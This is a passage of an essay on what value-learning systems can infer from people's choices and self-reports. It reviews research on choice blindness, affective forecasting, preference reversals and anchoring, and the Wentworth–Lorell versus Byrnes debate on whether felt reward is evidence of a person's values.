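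Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26% in total. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some of these reasons could only apply to the wrong face, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real ones.

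Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and colleagues later said in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that they introduced the method because nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, despite its fame. The same group then tried the method on moral opinions, in an experiment they described in 2012. 160 people filled in a questionnaire, and a hidden strip of paper reversed the meaning of two of their answers. When the participants read their answers aloud, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for it.

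People may notice a swap and say nothing, perhaps because they think they made a mistake or don't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues found signs of it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), a study of 64 people who chose between pictures on a computer. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more after swaps, whether or not participants reported the swaps. Participants also often failed to mention swaps that they later said they had noticed.

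Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps without reporting them, which seems too strong. People's pupils could widen at an unexpected picture without their knowing what was wrong, and those who pick out the swaps after hearing about the trick may be partly guessing. Some of the comparisons also involved very few people. Still, other results suggest that social pressure affects whether people report swaps. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

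The effect has appeared in many kinds of choice, but its size varies. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps immediately and over half when asked afterwards. The figures in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* were 19% immediately and 61% in total. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected about 40% of changes to their own ratings. The original 13% therefore probably understates how much people notice. But people can sometimes give a sincere and detailed explanation of a choice they never made, unless everyone who praised the wrong woman's hair was playing along.

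### Do people know what they weigh?

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied everyday decisions in a series of experiments with 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices.

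The weights people reported agreed well with the estimated weights. The correlation, calculated for each person and then averaged, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Morris and colleagues described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. People knew less about their method of choosing, such as whether they had ignored all but one attribute. Between 35% and 47% described it correctly, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

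People seem to know something about their choices that others cannot work out by observing them. Nisbett and Wilson thought that an outside observer could usually explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing other participants all of someone's choices and paying them to estimate accurately how much weight that person gave each attribute. The observers' average correlations were 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices.

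*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. Participants chose between hypothetical high schools, then reported how much weight they had given to features such as test results and graduation rates. Across four studies, the average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices 16–21% of the time. Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't have produced a correlation of 1, because estimates from 14 choices are noisy. In the first study, the correlation was 0.79 for simulated parents who applied their reported weights exactly and 0.52 for real participants.

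These correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so a high score means that someone who says size matters more than traffic does give size more weight. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, so a high score means that people who say test results matter a lot give them more weight than others do. People can more easily score well on the within-person measure just by knowing what most people care about, although the observers' results show that Morris's participants knew more than that. Morris's participants had also been told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those choosing homes used only one attribute.

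This evidence is moderately encouraging for a value learner. People can often say which features of a home matter to them, especially if someone asks soon after they have made many similar choices. They are less reliable at judging how much more or less they care about a feature than other people do. Choosing a school may also involve many features they have never had to weigh against each other.

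### Predicting how it will feel

People can know why they want something and still be wrong about how much they will enjoy it. Psychologists call a person's prediction of how something will make them feel an affective forecast. In a study published in 1998, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after their university decided whether to give them tenure, a permanent post. They also asked former assistant professors how happy they were. Those still waiting expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness for several years, but among the former assistant professors, those who had received tenure were not reliably happier than those who hadn't.

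Gilbert and Wilson think that when people predict how an event will make them feel, they imagine the event and forget everything else that will be happening in their lives. People also underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment. In a later study, football fans made less extreme predictions about how a game would affect their happiness if they had first planned an ordinary day after it.

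The tenure study compared separate groups of people, who may have differed in other ways. Paul Eastwick and colleagues avoided this problem in 2008 by following people in relationships for nine months. Those who broke up were less distressed than they had predicted. A forecast that is too extreme can still be informative. Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed earlier studies in 2012 and found that people who predicted stronger feelings tended to have them, though the correlation was modest.

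In 2006 Deborah Kermer, working with Wilson, Gilbert and Erin Driver-Linn, extended the idea to loss aversion, people's tendency to give more weight to losses than to gains. In one study, participants could win $5 or lose $3 on a coin toss. They expected losing to affect them more than winning, but when they gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted. Kermer and colleagues concluded that losses outweighed gains more in people's forecasts than in their feelings. If so, a value learner that observes someone refusing a fair bet may be learning about a mistaken forecast rather than how much the loss would hurt.

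Other research gives reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that people rate a loss by comparing it with other losses and a gain by comparing it with other gains, so the ratings may not be on the same scale. When people compared a gain and a loss directly, they again judged the loss to have more impact. Dawson and Johnson's British survey also found that actual financial losses hurt about twice as much as gains pleased. People may get over losing $3 in a laboratory more easily than losing a large part of their income.

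Linda Levine and colleagues raised a more general objection in 2012, arguing that mismatched questions had exaggerated the bias. Suppose a student predicts that she will feel 3 out of 10 if she fails an exam. A week after she fails, a researcher asks how she feels in general, and she says 6 because she is having lunch with friends. But she may have been predicting how she would feel about the exam, and if the researcher asked about that, she might still say 3. Comparing her prediction with the 6 would then overstate her error. Levine and colleagues found that people predicted their feelings about an event much more accurately than their feelings in general.

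Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias also appears in studies that ask the same question before and after. Later work by Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues gives some support to both sides. In 2019 they reported that students waiting for exam grades and Americans waiting for the result of the 2016 election predicted fairly accurately how intense their emotions about the event would be. Their predictions were less accurate about how often they would feel those emotions and about their general mood.

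Ruth may be right that she would love her child intensely but wrong about how an ordinary day with the child would feel. If she had been asked only whether a child would make her happy, her answer could have been about either her love for the child or her daily life.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Some questions have no stable answer to get wrong. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments with pairs of bets, one likely to win a small amount and the other less likely to win a larger amount. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott later used this pair:

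| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

When people choose between a safe bet and a long shot, they often take the safe bet but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Someone might choose the safe bet, for example, yet ask $6 for the long shot and only $4 for the safe bet. In one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, 127 of 173 students were inconsistent in this way every time they chose a safe bet.

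Economists suspected that the students hadn't taken the task seriously, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with people gambling their own money. They found the same reversals. Grether and Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, but reversals were no less common when they used real payoffs.

One explanation is that people pay more attention to dollar amounts when they set a price and to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. They may still have a preference. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that most reversals came from people setting too high a price on the long shot, so the choice may be closer to what they want. But a value learner that had only the prices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one that had only the choices.

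What people will pay for a product can also depend on a number unrelated to it. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), an MIT economics lecture, presents the main experiment on this alongside a 1964 method for measuring what people would pay. Each person bids the most they would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and the person buys at that price if it is no higher than their bid. If a keyboard is worth $40 to a student and she bids $60, she may have to buy it for $55. If she bids $20, she may miss the chance to buy it for $30. She does best to bid $40, but to do so she has to know what the keyboard is worth to her.

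In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price, say whether they would buy various products for that amount, and then bid on them. Students with numbers in the top fifth bid an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth bid $16. But nearly all the students bid more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. Their relative bids were consistent across products, though the overall level was arbitrary.

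Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects in 2012, and a replication of another of Ariely's experiments, on payments for listening to unpleasant noises, also found a much weaker effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect, smaller than the original. Arbitrary numbers probably do influence what people will pay, but we shouldn't assume that they typically triple it.

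The students seemed to know that they preferred a keyboard to a trackball, but not how many dollars the keyboard was worth to them. Ruth may have a similar difficulty deciding whether to have a child. She may think about old age and say yes when asked whether she would regret never having one, but think about her free evenings and say no when asked whether she would give them up for ten years. Both answers could be honest and correct.

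### How Ruth might find out

Philosophers disagree about how people know their own desires. In a 2018 book, Alex Byrne argues that people mostly learn whether they want something by thinking about the thing itself rather than about their own minds. To find out whether you want a beer, you think about the beer, and if having one seems desirable, you conclude that you want it. This account explains how people can usually answer such questions immediately without any special inner sense.

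When Ruth looks outward, having a child seems desirable because of the love and company, and not having one seems desirable because of the freedom. Using Byrne's method, she would conclude, probably correctly, that she wants both, but she couldn't tell which she wants more. She might also think raising a child is wonderful but feel no desire to do it. Byrne accepts that the method has exceptions, but Ruth would need other evidence to know whether her case is one of them.

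Krista Lawlor thinks this evidence comes from one's own feelings and imaginings. Her main example, from 2009, is very close to Ruth's. Katherine has a young son and wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away clothes he has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She infers that she wants another child, and when she says so to herself, she feels settled.

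This seems more useful to Ruth, because it lets her learn something over time. But she has to work out what caused each feeling. A pang when a friend announces a pregnancy might come from wanting a child, from fear of losing the friend, or from being reminded of her age. Nisbett and Wilson's readers relied on common-sense theories in this kind of situation, and Ruth's culture has a ready-made theory about what such a pang means in a woman of 37. Feeling settled afterwards is some evidence, but she might feel settled only because she has stopped deliberating.

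Peter Carruthers argues in a 2011 book that people learn about their own attitudes with the same mental system they use to interpret others. In his account, this system has no direct access to desires and works from behaviour, circumstances, and sensory material such as inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. His theory can easily explain why people in the choice-blindness experiments give sincere reasons for choices they never made, since they are interpreting the photograph in front of them as they would interpret someone else's choice.

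Morris's results are compatible with this account, even though people knew their own weights better than observers did. The observers saw only the choices, while the choosers also had their inner speech, such as "too much traffic", which counts as evidence on Carruthers's account. The results count against the stronger claim that people know themselves only as well as a stranger would, but Carruthers doesn't need that claim. On his account, Ruth has more evidence than her sister, but her sister may interpret it better. She might notice, for instance, that Ruth cheers up whenever a plan to have a child falls through.

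Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people know their own feelings very well. In a 2008 paper he describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He sincerely looks for the anger, doesn't find it, and denies it, but he thinks she is usually right because she can read his face. If Schwitzgebel is right, Ruth may misidentify the pang before she starts to explain it. That is a problem for both Lawlor and Carruthers, but less so for Byrne, whose method doesn't start from a feeling.

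Schwitzgebel also treats attitudes as patterns in how a person tends to act, feel and think. If Ruth longs for a child when she is alone but dreads the idea when she is with other people's children, she may fit neither the pattern of wanting a child nor that of not wanting one. "I'm not sure" would then describe her accurately, and more introspection wouldn't produce a better description. This seems the best account of Ruth if her mixed reactions persist. If they don't, Lawlor's method gives her the best chance of finding out whether she wants a child, provided that she treats each feeling as only partial evidence of what she wants.

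### Where people do know

Ruth's case is hard partly because she can't practise. She has never had a child, will make the choice at most a few times, and will have to wait years for most of the consequences. People know much better what they want when the choice is familiar. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years knows whether she likes it with milk, and she has had thousands of chances to correct a mistake.

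Experiments on prices also suggest that experience makes people less open to irrelevant influences. In 2015 Jonathan Alevy, Craig Landry and John List reported that irrelevant numbers influenced some consumers in unfamiliar situations but not experienced consumers. In a second experiment, the effect on market prices disappeared after a few rounds of trading. Participants in Morris's experiments also had practice, since they made 100 similar choices before describing their weights.

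People don't always know what they want, even when the choice is between familiar things. In 2010 Hall, Johansson and colleagues let shoppers at a supermarket choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the rejected one to taste or smell again. The shoppers noticed only about a third of the swaps. Jam and tea are familiar, but the particular samples were new, and the shoppers had little reason to care which they got.

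When people strongly want to avoid something, they are usually right that it would be bad. They don't need careful questioning to learn that they would rather avoid a painful shock or an hour of an unpleasant noise, and when people predict their feelings, they mostly misjudge how strong or lasting a feeling will be, rather than whether it will be good or bad. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood throughout a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy people's, although healthy people expected life on dialysis to be much worse. The healthy people were still right to want to avoid kidney disease, even though they misjudged how it would feel to live with it.

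People also have some knowledge that they can't easily put into words. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment on doctors who had decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw charts of how much weight 12 doctors' decisions, including their own, had given to each factor, and picked the three they thought were most like their own. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. By contrast, in an earlier study of 13 stockbrokers, the brokers' stated weights correlated at only 0.34 with the weights implied by their decisions.

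### What more questions could repair

People's mistakes about their own reasons are often the easiest to reduce. A learner can ask soon after a person makes a choice, ask what they were looking for rather than everything that influenced them, and let them choose between descriptions instead of inventing one. It could also test an explanation: if an accountant says she works on Sundays to impress a senior partner, the learner can ask what she would do if the partner retired.

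But asking people for reasons can change what they choose. In 1993 Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home, and asked some of them to explain their reactions first. Those students were more likely than the others to choose a humorous poster over an art print, and were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. It may be easier to think of reasons for liking a humorous poster than an art print. This was a single experiment about posters, but it suggests that a learner shouldn't ask Ruth to justify every feeling she has about children.

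Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish people who lack access to a mental process from people who are motivated not to know about it. If Ruth's partner doesn't want a child, and she therefore avoids the thought that she does, repeatedly asking her whether she wants one may only make her better at avoiding it. Besides introspection, Wilson and Dunn discuss self-perception, in which people learn about themselves by observing what they do. Ruth might learn more from noticing how often she offers to look after her niece than from talking about motherhood again.

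Questions about details that people overlook can help them predict how they will feel. The football fans made more moderate predictions after thinking about an ordinary day, so a learner could ask Ruth to imagine a Tuesday with a four-year-old, including breakfast, work and bedtime. It could also tell her about other people's experiences. In a speed-dating experiment that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2009, women predicted more accurately how much they would enjoy a date when they saw another woman's rating of the same man than when they saw his photograph and profile.

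Parents' reports are a limited guide to parenthood, because they may be affected by the same rationalising that makes disappointments easier to bear, and because the average parent may be unlike Ruth. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that nobody can know what having their first child will be like for them until they have one, partly because the experience may change what they care about. If Paul is right, no number of questions will remove all of Ruth's ignorance. But Ruth can still learn about lost sleep and the cost of childcare without knowing what it is like to be a parent.

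Asking more questions helps least when a preference is unsettled, because there is nothing yet to uncover, but it can help detect this. A learner could ask Ruth the same question in different words, on different days and in different moods. If she gave conflicting answers only when she was tired, the learner could allow for her tiredness. If her answer changed whenever the wording did, asking a thousand more times would measure the effect of the wording precisely without showing what she wants.

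Asking people what they prefer can also create the preference it was supposed to measure. Taya, Gupta and colleagues note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014) that people in choice-blindness experiments can come to prefer an option they had rejected, once they believe they chose it. Something similar may happen when people learn to be consistent. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported that people largely stopped reversing their preferences between bets after experimenters had repeatedly made money from their inconsistency. Participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or just adopted a rule that stopped them losing money.

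If Ruth decides after a year of the learner's thoughtful questions that she wants a child, the learner still won't know whether she wanted one at the start. Its questions might have influenced her decision, for example if it asked more about old age than about free evenings. That isn't necessarily bad, since people often make up their minds by talking to someone.

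## Whether felt reward is evidence of one's values

Suppose Ruth looks after her niece for a month, enjoys it far more than she expected, and says she now knows that she wants a child. She may have wanted one already, or the month may have created the wish, and the two would probably feel the same to her.

Alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people use reward as evidence to find out what they value. Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, argues instead that reward creates and removes desires, and he sees no reason to think this process leads towards a fixed set of values. By "reward", both sides mean a signal in the brain, which a person may notice as pleasure, disgust or relief.

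### The argument from having been wrong

Wentworth and Lorell's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often say that they were wrong about what they wanted.
2. To be wrong they must have had a belief, so people have beliefs about their own values and revise them.
3. Revising a belief takes evidence.
4. Reward signals are that evidence.
5. People therefore learn about their values from reward, much as they learn about other things from other evidence.

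The first premise covers people such as a woman who tries something she wanted and finds it dull, or a man who pursued a goal for years and now thinks he was following a social script. They talk about what they used to think they wanted, though they could just say that one urge had replaced another. Wentworth and Lorell take this as strong evidence that something in the brain works like a belief about values.

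The way people talk about their values seems to be limited evidence that felt reward reveals those values. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made, so the way people talk about their minds can be a poor guide to how their minds work. People also say that they used to care about football and no longer do, which describes a change in their values without implying that they were mistaken about them.

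The second premise relies on a distinction between learning and "learning about". A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something only if it has an internal picture of that thing and corrects the picture to match it. The skin on a guitarist's fingers adapts by hardening where the strings press, but it has no internal picture of the strings. A driver who hears that a bridge has closed and plans a new route has learned about the bridge. Wentworth and Lorell claim that people learn about their values in this stronger sense.

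Evidence about values is harder to find than evidence about bridges, because facts about the world don't by themselves determine what anyone should value (the is–ought gap). Wentworth and Lorell connect this gap to a second puzzle, the role of reward in the brain. Reward seems to affect what people come to value, but it isn't the same thing as their values. They propose, as "a natural guess", that reward is evidence about a person's values, which would answer both puzzles.

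This closes less of the gap than their title suggests. If Ruth learns from her month that she values looking after children, she has learned a fact about herself, but not whether she ought to act on it. Some reward may also never reach the part of the mind that forms beliefs. The cocaine users who preferred a dose they couldn't feel drew no conclusion from it, although it influenced their choices.

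### Eating ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the idea with someone who eats escamoles for the first time. She enjoys the taste, and this reward leads her to believe that escamoles are good. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her opinion of them.

Next, someone tells her that escamoles are very healthy. She already values health, so she raises her opinion again, without any new feeling of reward. Finally, she recalls that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth, so she would probably have felt disgusted whether or not eating larvae went against her values. She therefore gives the disgust less weight and partly restores her opinion, though she may still feel some disgust.

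Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Either rain or a sprinkler can make a pavement wet, so someone who sees a wet pavement will suspect rain. If she then learns that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely again.

Here is how this works for disgust, using invented numbers. Suppose that before feeling disgusted, she thinks there is a 30% chance that eating larvae goes against her values. Suppose also that the chance of disgust depends on two independent causes.

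| Causes present | Chance of disgust |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Eating larvae goes against her values | 80% |
| She has an inborn aversion to insects | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

At first she doesn't think of the inborn aversion, so she compares 80% with 5%. By Bayes' rule, the disgust multiplies the odds by 80/5 = 16, which takes them from 3:7 to 48:7, a probability of 87%. Once she is sure she has the aversion, she should compare 90% with 50% instead. The disgust then multiplies the original odds by only 1.8, for a probability of 44%. If the aversion always caused disgust, she would learn nothing about her values from feeling it.

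Wentworth and Lorell regard explaining away as a prediction of their account, and they expect other familiar features of reasoning from evidence to appear too. Some of these wouldn't help to test the account. For example, someone's tenth good meal should change her mind less than her first, but the ordinary update rule for reward prediction errors also predicts this.

A bigger problem is that she has to decide in advance which reactions belong to her values. One reader asked how anyone knows that inborn reactions aren't values. The pleasure of a rich taste is probably inborn too, so she could explain away her enjoyment in the first step just as she explained away her disgust. If all rewards come from inborn mechanisms, she might have no evidence left after applying this reasoning consistently. Wentworth and Lorell don't supply the principle she needs to keep the pleasure as evidence while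 discounting the disgust.

### Values as a pattern in reward

Wentworth and Lorell treat what people say, what they choose and how good they feel at a given moment as useful but sometimes unreliable proxies for their values. Their second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), argues that values are real only in the sense that a fictional character is.

Readers can have true and false beliefs about Harry Potter, predict what he will do and discover new things about him, although he exists only in books and films. The concept is useful because those books and films are much easier to describe as being about one boy. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that her reward signals are easier to describe as the product of one consistent set of valuations. She can see her values only through those signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that whether people's rewards fit such a description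 is an empirical question. If someone's rewards did not fit one, a sceptic would be right that she had no values to discover.

Rats start to like salt when they lack sodium, and one reader suggested that they valued a balanced body all along. By the post's test, this is correct if it gives the most compact description of the rats' rewards. Suppose a rat tastes salt every day for a year and dislikes it except during one 30-day sodium shortage. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits.

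| Description of the rat's values | Extra information needed |
|---|---|
| It dislikes salt, with 30 exceptions listed by date | 30 × 8.5 = 255 bits |
| Its values changed at the start and end of the shortage | 2 × 8.5 = 17 bits |
| It always values having enough sodium | A slightly longer rule, say 10 bits |

The third description is the shortest, but it works only if the observer already has a record of the rat's sodium levels. An observer without that record would do better to say that the rat's values changed twice. Whether values changed can therefore depend on what else the observer knows.

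Wentworth and Lorell use the same test when something alters a person's rewards. Ageing and pregnancy can alter rewards for a long time, so Wentworth and Lorell say that the person's values have changed. A person may also think she values power, then find that she hates the idea of trampling on people to get it. If she would always have felt this way, she has corrected a belief about her values, which have not changed.

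A drug rush fits neither description. Wentworth and Lorell compare it to half of a television screen turning blue. The viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square, because televisions often fail like that. An agent that treats reward as evidence in this way has less reason to tamper with its reward signal, since tampering would only spoil the evidence. Wentworth and Lorell note that Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had proposed an idealised version of this design, mainly to discourage such tampering.

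A reader of the first post objected that nothing makes the "faulty television" description correct. One person may say that pornography hijacks his reward system, while another says that enjoying it is part of what he values. Both descriptions fit all the rewards either person has felt.

The reply was that useful concepts often have some uncertainty that no data can remove. In a simple model of a gas, someone who knew every particle's velocity would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. But that uncertainty shrinks with more particles, from about 8% with a hundred to less than 0.1% with a million. Another thousand drug rushes wouldn't help decide whether they count as evidence of someone's values, because both descriptions predict them equally well. The answer depends on what each person assumed at the start, a point conceded in the reply.

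### Byrnes on how reward shapes desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) describes two learning processes in the brain. One updates beliefs using sensory information, and the other updates desires using reward, by something like the rule for reward prediction errors. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, but their desires stay the same. Someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant comes to want to do it again. If depression later makes an activity unpleasant, the desire for it disappears.

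Desires can be very different from the rewards that produced them. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes calls the attractive or repellent quality of a thought its valence. He argues that all valence originates in inborn drives, such as the drives to eat when hungry and to be liked, and spreads from one idea to another. If a "like" often appears just after someone opens Twitter, the idea of opening Twitter becomes attractive too.

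Thoughts about oneself also have valence. A smoker may find the idea of a cigarette attractive but dislike the idea of craving one. Byrnes thinks this is why people describe unwelcome urges as outside forces. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, revised in 2026, he points out that noble desires have causes similar to those of urges. When someone is hungry, a hormone from the stomach acts on neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He thinks desires for truth and justice depend on other neurons there, probably a centimetre or two away.

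In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes attributes most of people's preferences about their own desires to what he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to receive other people's approval or even imagine it. On this view, the desires people regard as truly their own are roughly those that would impress their friends and heroes. The woman who ate the larvae may have disowned her disgust because she likes to think of herself as an adventurous eater. Approval Reward is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes says researchers haven't worked out all the details.

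Byrnes also doubts that reflection has a fixed endpoint. The theorems that follow from a set of axioms don't depend on the order in which a mathematician proves them. But someone who reflects on her desires may come to like a new way of deciding, such as trusting her gut, and this changes how she reflects from then on. She may reach different conclusions depending on where she starts, or keep cycling through the same ones.

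Philosophers have a related dispute about whether a pleasant feeling commands "more of this!" or represents something as valuable. Carruthers defends the second view in *On Valence*, but by value he means adaptive value, roughly how useful something is for survival and reproduction. His view therefore doesn't necessarily support Wentworth and Lorell. A sweet taste could correctly represent sugar as useful to the body without being evidence of what a person cares about.

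### A drug that blocks craving

Suppose a drug stops cigarettes from being rewarding, and after a few weeks a smoker no longer craves them. Both accounts can explain this, but they suggest different things about what he learns and whether his knowing about the drug matters. The predictions in the table are inferences from the two accounts.

| | If reward is evidence of values | If reward shapes desires |
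|---|---|---|
| He knows about the drug | He attributes the missing reward to the drug and largely keeps his opinion of how much he values smoking | His desire to smoke fades |
| Someone gives him the drug secretly | He concludes that he values smoking less than he thought | His desire fades about as much |
| The drug wears off | If he knew about it, his opinion stays the same; if not, he may revise it after enjoying a cigarette | His desire stays weak until smoking is rewarding again |

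An experiment could compare the first two rows, since only the evidence account gives his knowledge of the drug a central role. It would have to measure his opinion of what he values separately from his urge to smoke, because both accounts might be right, one about the opinion and the other about the urge. Wentworth and Lorell offer no such experiment, and their evidence is mostly how people talk and their own experience of reflection.

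The smoker also has to decide which drug is misleading him. He might say that nicotine distorted his rewards and the new drug corrected them. A pastry chef who stopped enjoying butter after taking a similar drug would probably say that the drug had distorted her rewards.

Byrnes argues in a reply to the second post that people sort such cases by what they like to think about themselves. Some drug users say they value their drug and think it is wonderful. He also describes someone whose allergy pill makes him increasingly tired. At first he sees the tiredness as an obstacle to his work, but eventually he abandons his resolutions and just wants to sleep. He no longer regards the tiredness as interference, even though it still comes from the pill.

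The reply to Byrnes was that the two accounts are mostly compatible. A person can assign one value to smoking and another to being someone who pursues cigarettes, and learn about each from its own rewards. This describes a reluctant smoker well, but it doesn't establish which of the two valuations a helpful machine should treat as his values.

### The sadist who rejects his own pleasure

One reader imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but avoids it because he doesn't want to hurt people. If reward is evidence of values, his pleasure seems to show that he values cruelty.

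The reply used explaining away. The sadist's pleasure could come from an inborn sadistic response or from valuing other people's pain. The sadist is fairly sure he has the inborn response, so his pleasure is only weak evidence that he values other people's pain.

This explains how he can discount his pleasure, but not why he rejects cruelty. To explain that, he needs other evidence, such as distress when he thinks about his victims. A sadist who was proud of his cruelty could use the same method to discount his distress, by attributing it to an inborn fear of disapproval. The two men might have the same rewards and reach opposite conclusions because they made different assumptions about which reactions were really theirs.

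On Byrnes's account, the reluctant sadist dislikes the idea of himself hurting people, probably because people he admires would dislike it too. This suggests he might come to accept his cruelty if he joined a group that admired it. That implication is unsettling, but the account does explain why the two men differ.

### The teenager and his great cause

Wentworth and Lorell's examples include an adult embarrassed by what he considered life's highest purpose as a teenager. A reader objected that the teenager's values had changed, as people's values do when they mature. The reader also argued that someone who tries a thing and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about her values.

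This last point is often right. The accountant may have learned only what partners do all day. She would have learned something about her values only if she had already known that and still expected to enjoy the work.

Wentworth and Lorell's side answered a similar doubt by saying that the first post claims only that people's brains model the world as though those people had values to learn about. The post leaves open whether such values exist. The second post's test for whether a person has discovered his values or changed them is whether his rewards would have been the same earlier. If the teenager would have found his cause hollow after a week of living by it, the adult has discovered something about his younger self. If instead his rewards changed as he grew up, his values changed too.

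This test is harder to apply to people than to films. A viewer can replay a film to check whether a detail was there from the start, but nobody can go back and find out what rewards a teenager would have felt from things he never did. Byrnes mentions radical teenagers who tell their friends to shoot them if they become conservative. They evidently see becoming conservative as a change they should prevent, and if they later became happy conservatives, that wouldn't prove them wrong about what they valued at sixteen.

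Upbringing makes the distinction even harder to draw. One reader of the second post describes a child whose friends have a puritan work ethic and who learns to feel good about dutiful work. With different parents, the same child might have learned to enjoy solving puzzles instead. As an adult, he could find a consistent pattern in his rewards and correctly conclude that he values hard work, even though other people helped create that value.

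### Choosing one's own rewards

People sometimes influence their own future rewards. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. If felt reward is evidence of one's values, he is avoiding misleading evidence. By his own account, he is protecting his present desires from a change he doesn't want.

A reader of the second post imagined a more extreme case, in which someone's brain has lost all its reward signals. She can program new ones with a controller, so she could restore her old disgust at eating insects or invent new reactions. The reader asked how she could treat rewards she had made herself as evidence of anything. She would probably use her existing values to choose them, which suggests that her values are more than a pattern in her rewards.

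The reply was that she would still have stored estimates of what she valued and could use them to restore her old rewards, just as the owner of a messaging app who loses the main database can refill it from a temporary copy. Even so, the database is normally the authoritative record. A mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no reason to choose one set of rewards over another.

This comparison works only if the copy is accurate. Suppose the woman who wrongly believed that she valued power above everything else loses her rewards before she discovers her mistake. She uses the controller to make trampling on people feel good, because she thinks this will restore her old values. Her belief was false, but she has now made it true, and her new rewards will keep confirming it. The stored belief determines these rewards, so it is hard to see how they could still settle what she values.

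Ruth would face a milder version of this problem if she had a child. Wentworth and Lorell count pregnancy among the things that change people's values, so if she loved being a mother at 40, this would be evidence of what she valued then, but it wouldn't show that she had wanted a child at 37. Even the month with her niece might change what she wants, so a learner that suggested it should first ask whether she would mind that change.

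## What could count as a person's true values

A learner that asks Ruth whether she would mind a change in her wishes treats her present opinion as the authority on what she values. It could instead rely on what she does, what she enjoys, or what she would say if she knew more about being a parent, and these may not agree.

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed several things people might mean by aligning an AI system with someone. The system could follow her instructions, her revealed preferences (what her choices imply she wants), her informed preferences, or her interests. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could represent any of these, depending on how the system learns it. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers revealed preferences, while a method designed to correct for people's biases is meant to recover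 informed ones.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin proposes a test for such targets. A set of a person's values is a good target only if the possible lives that score highly by those values would be good for her.

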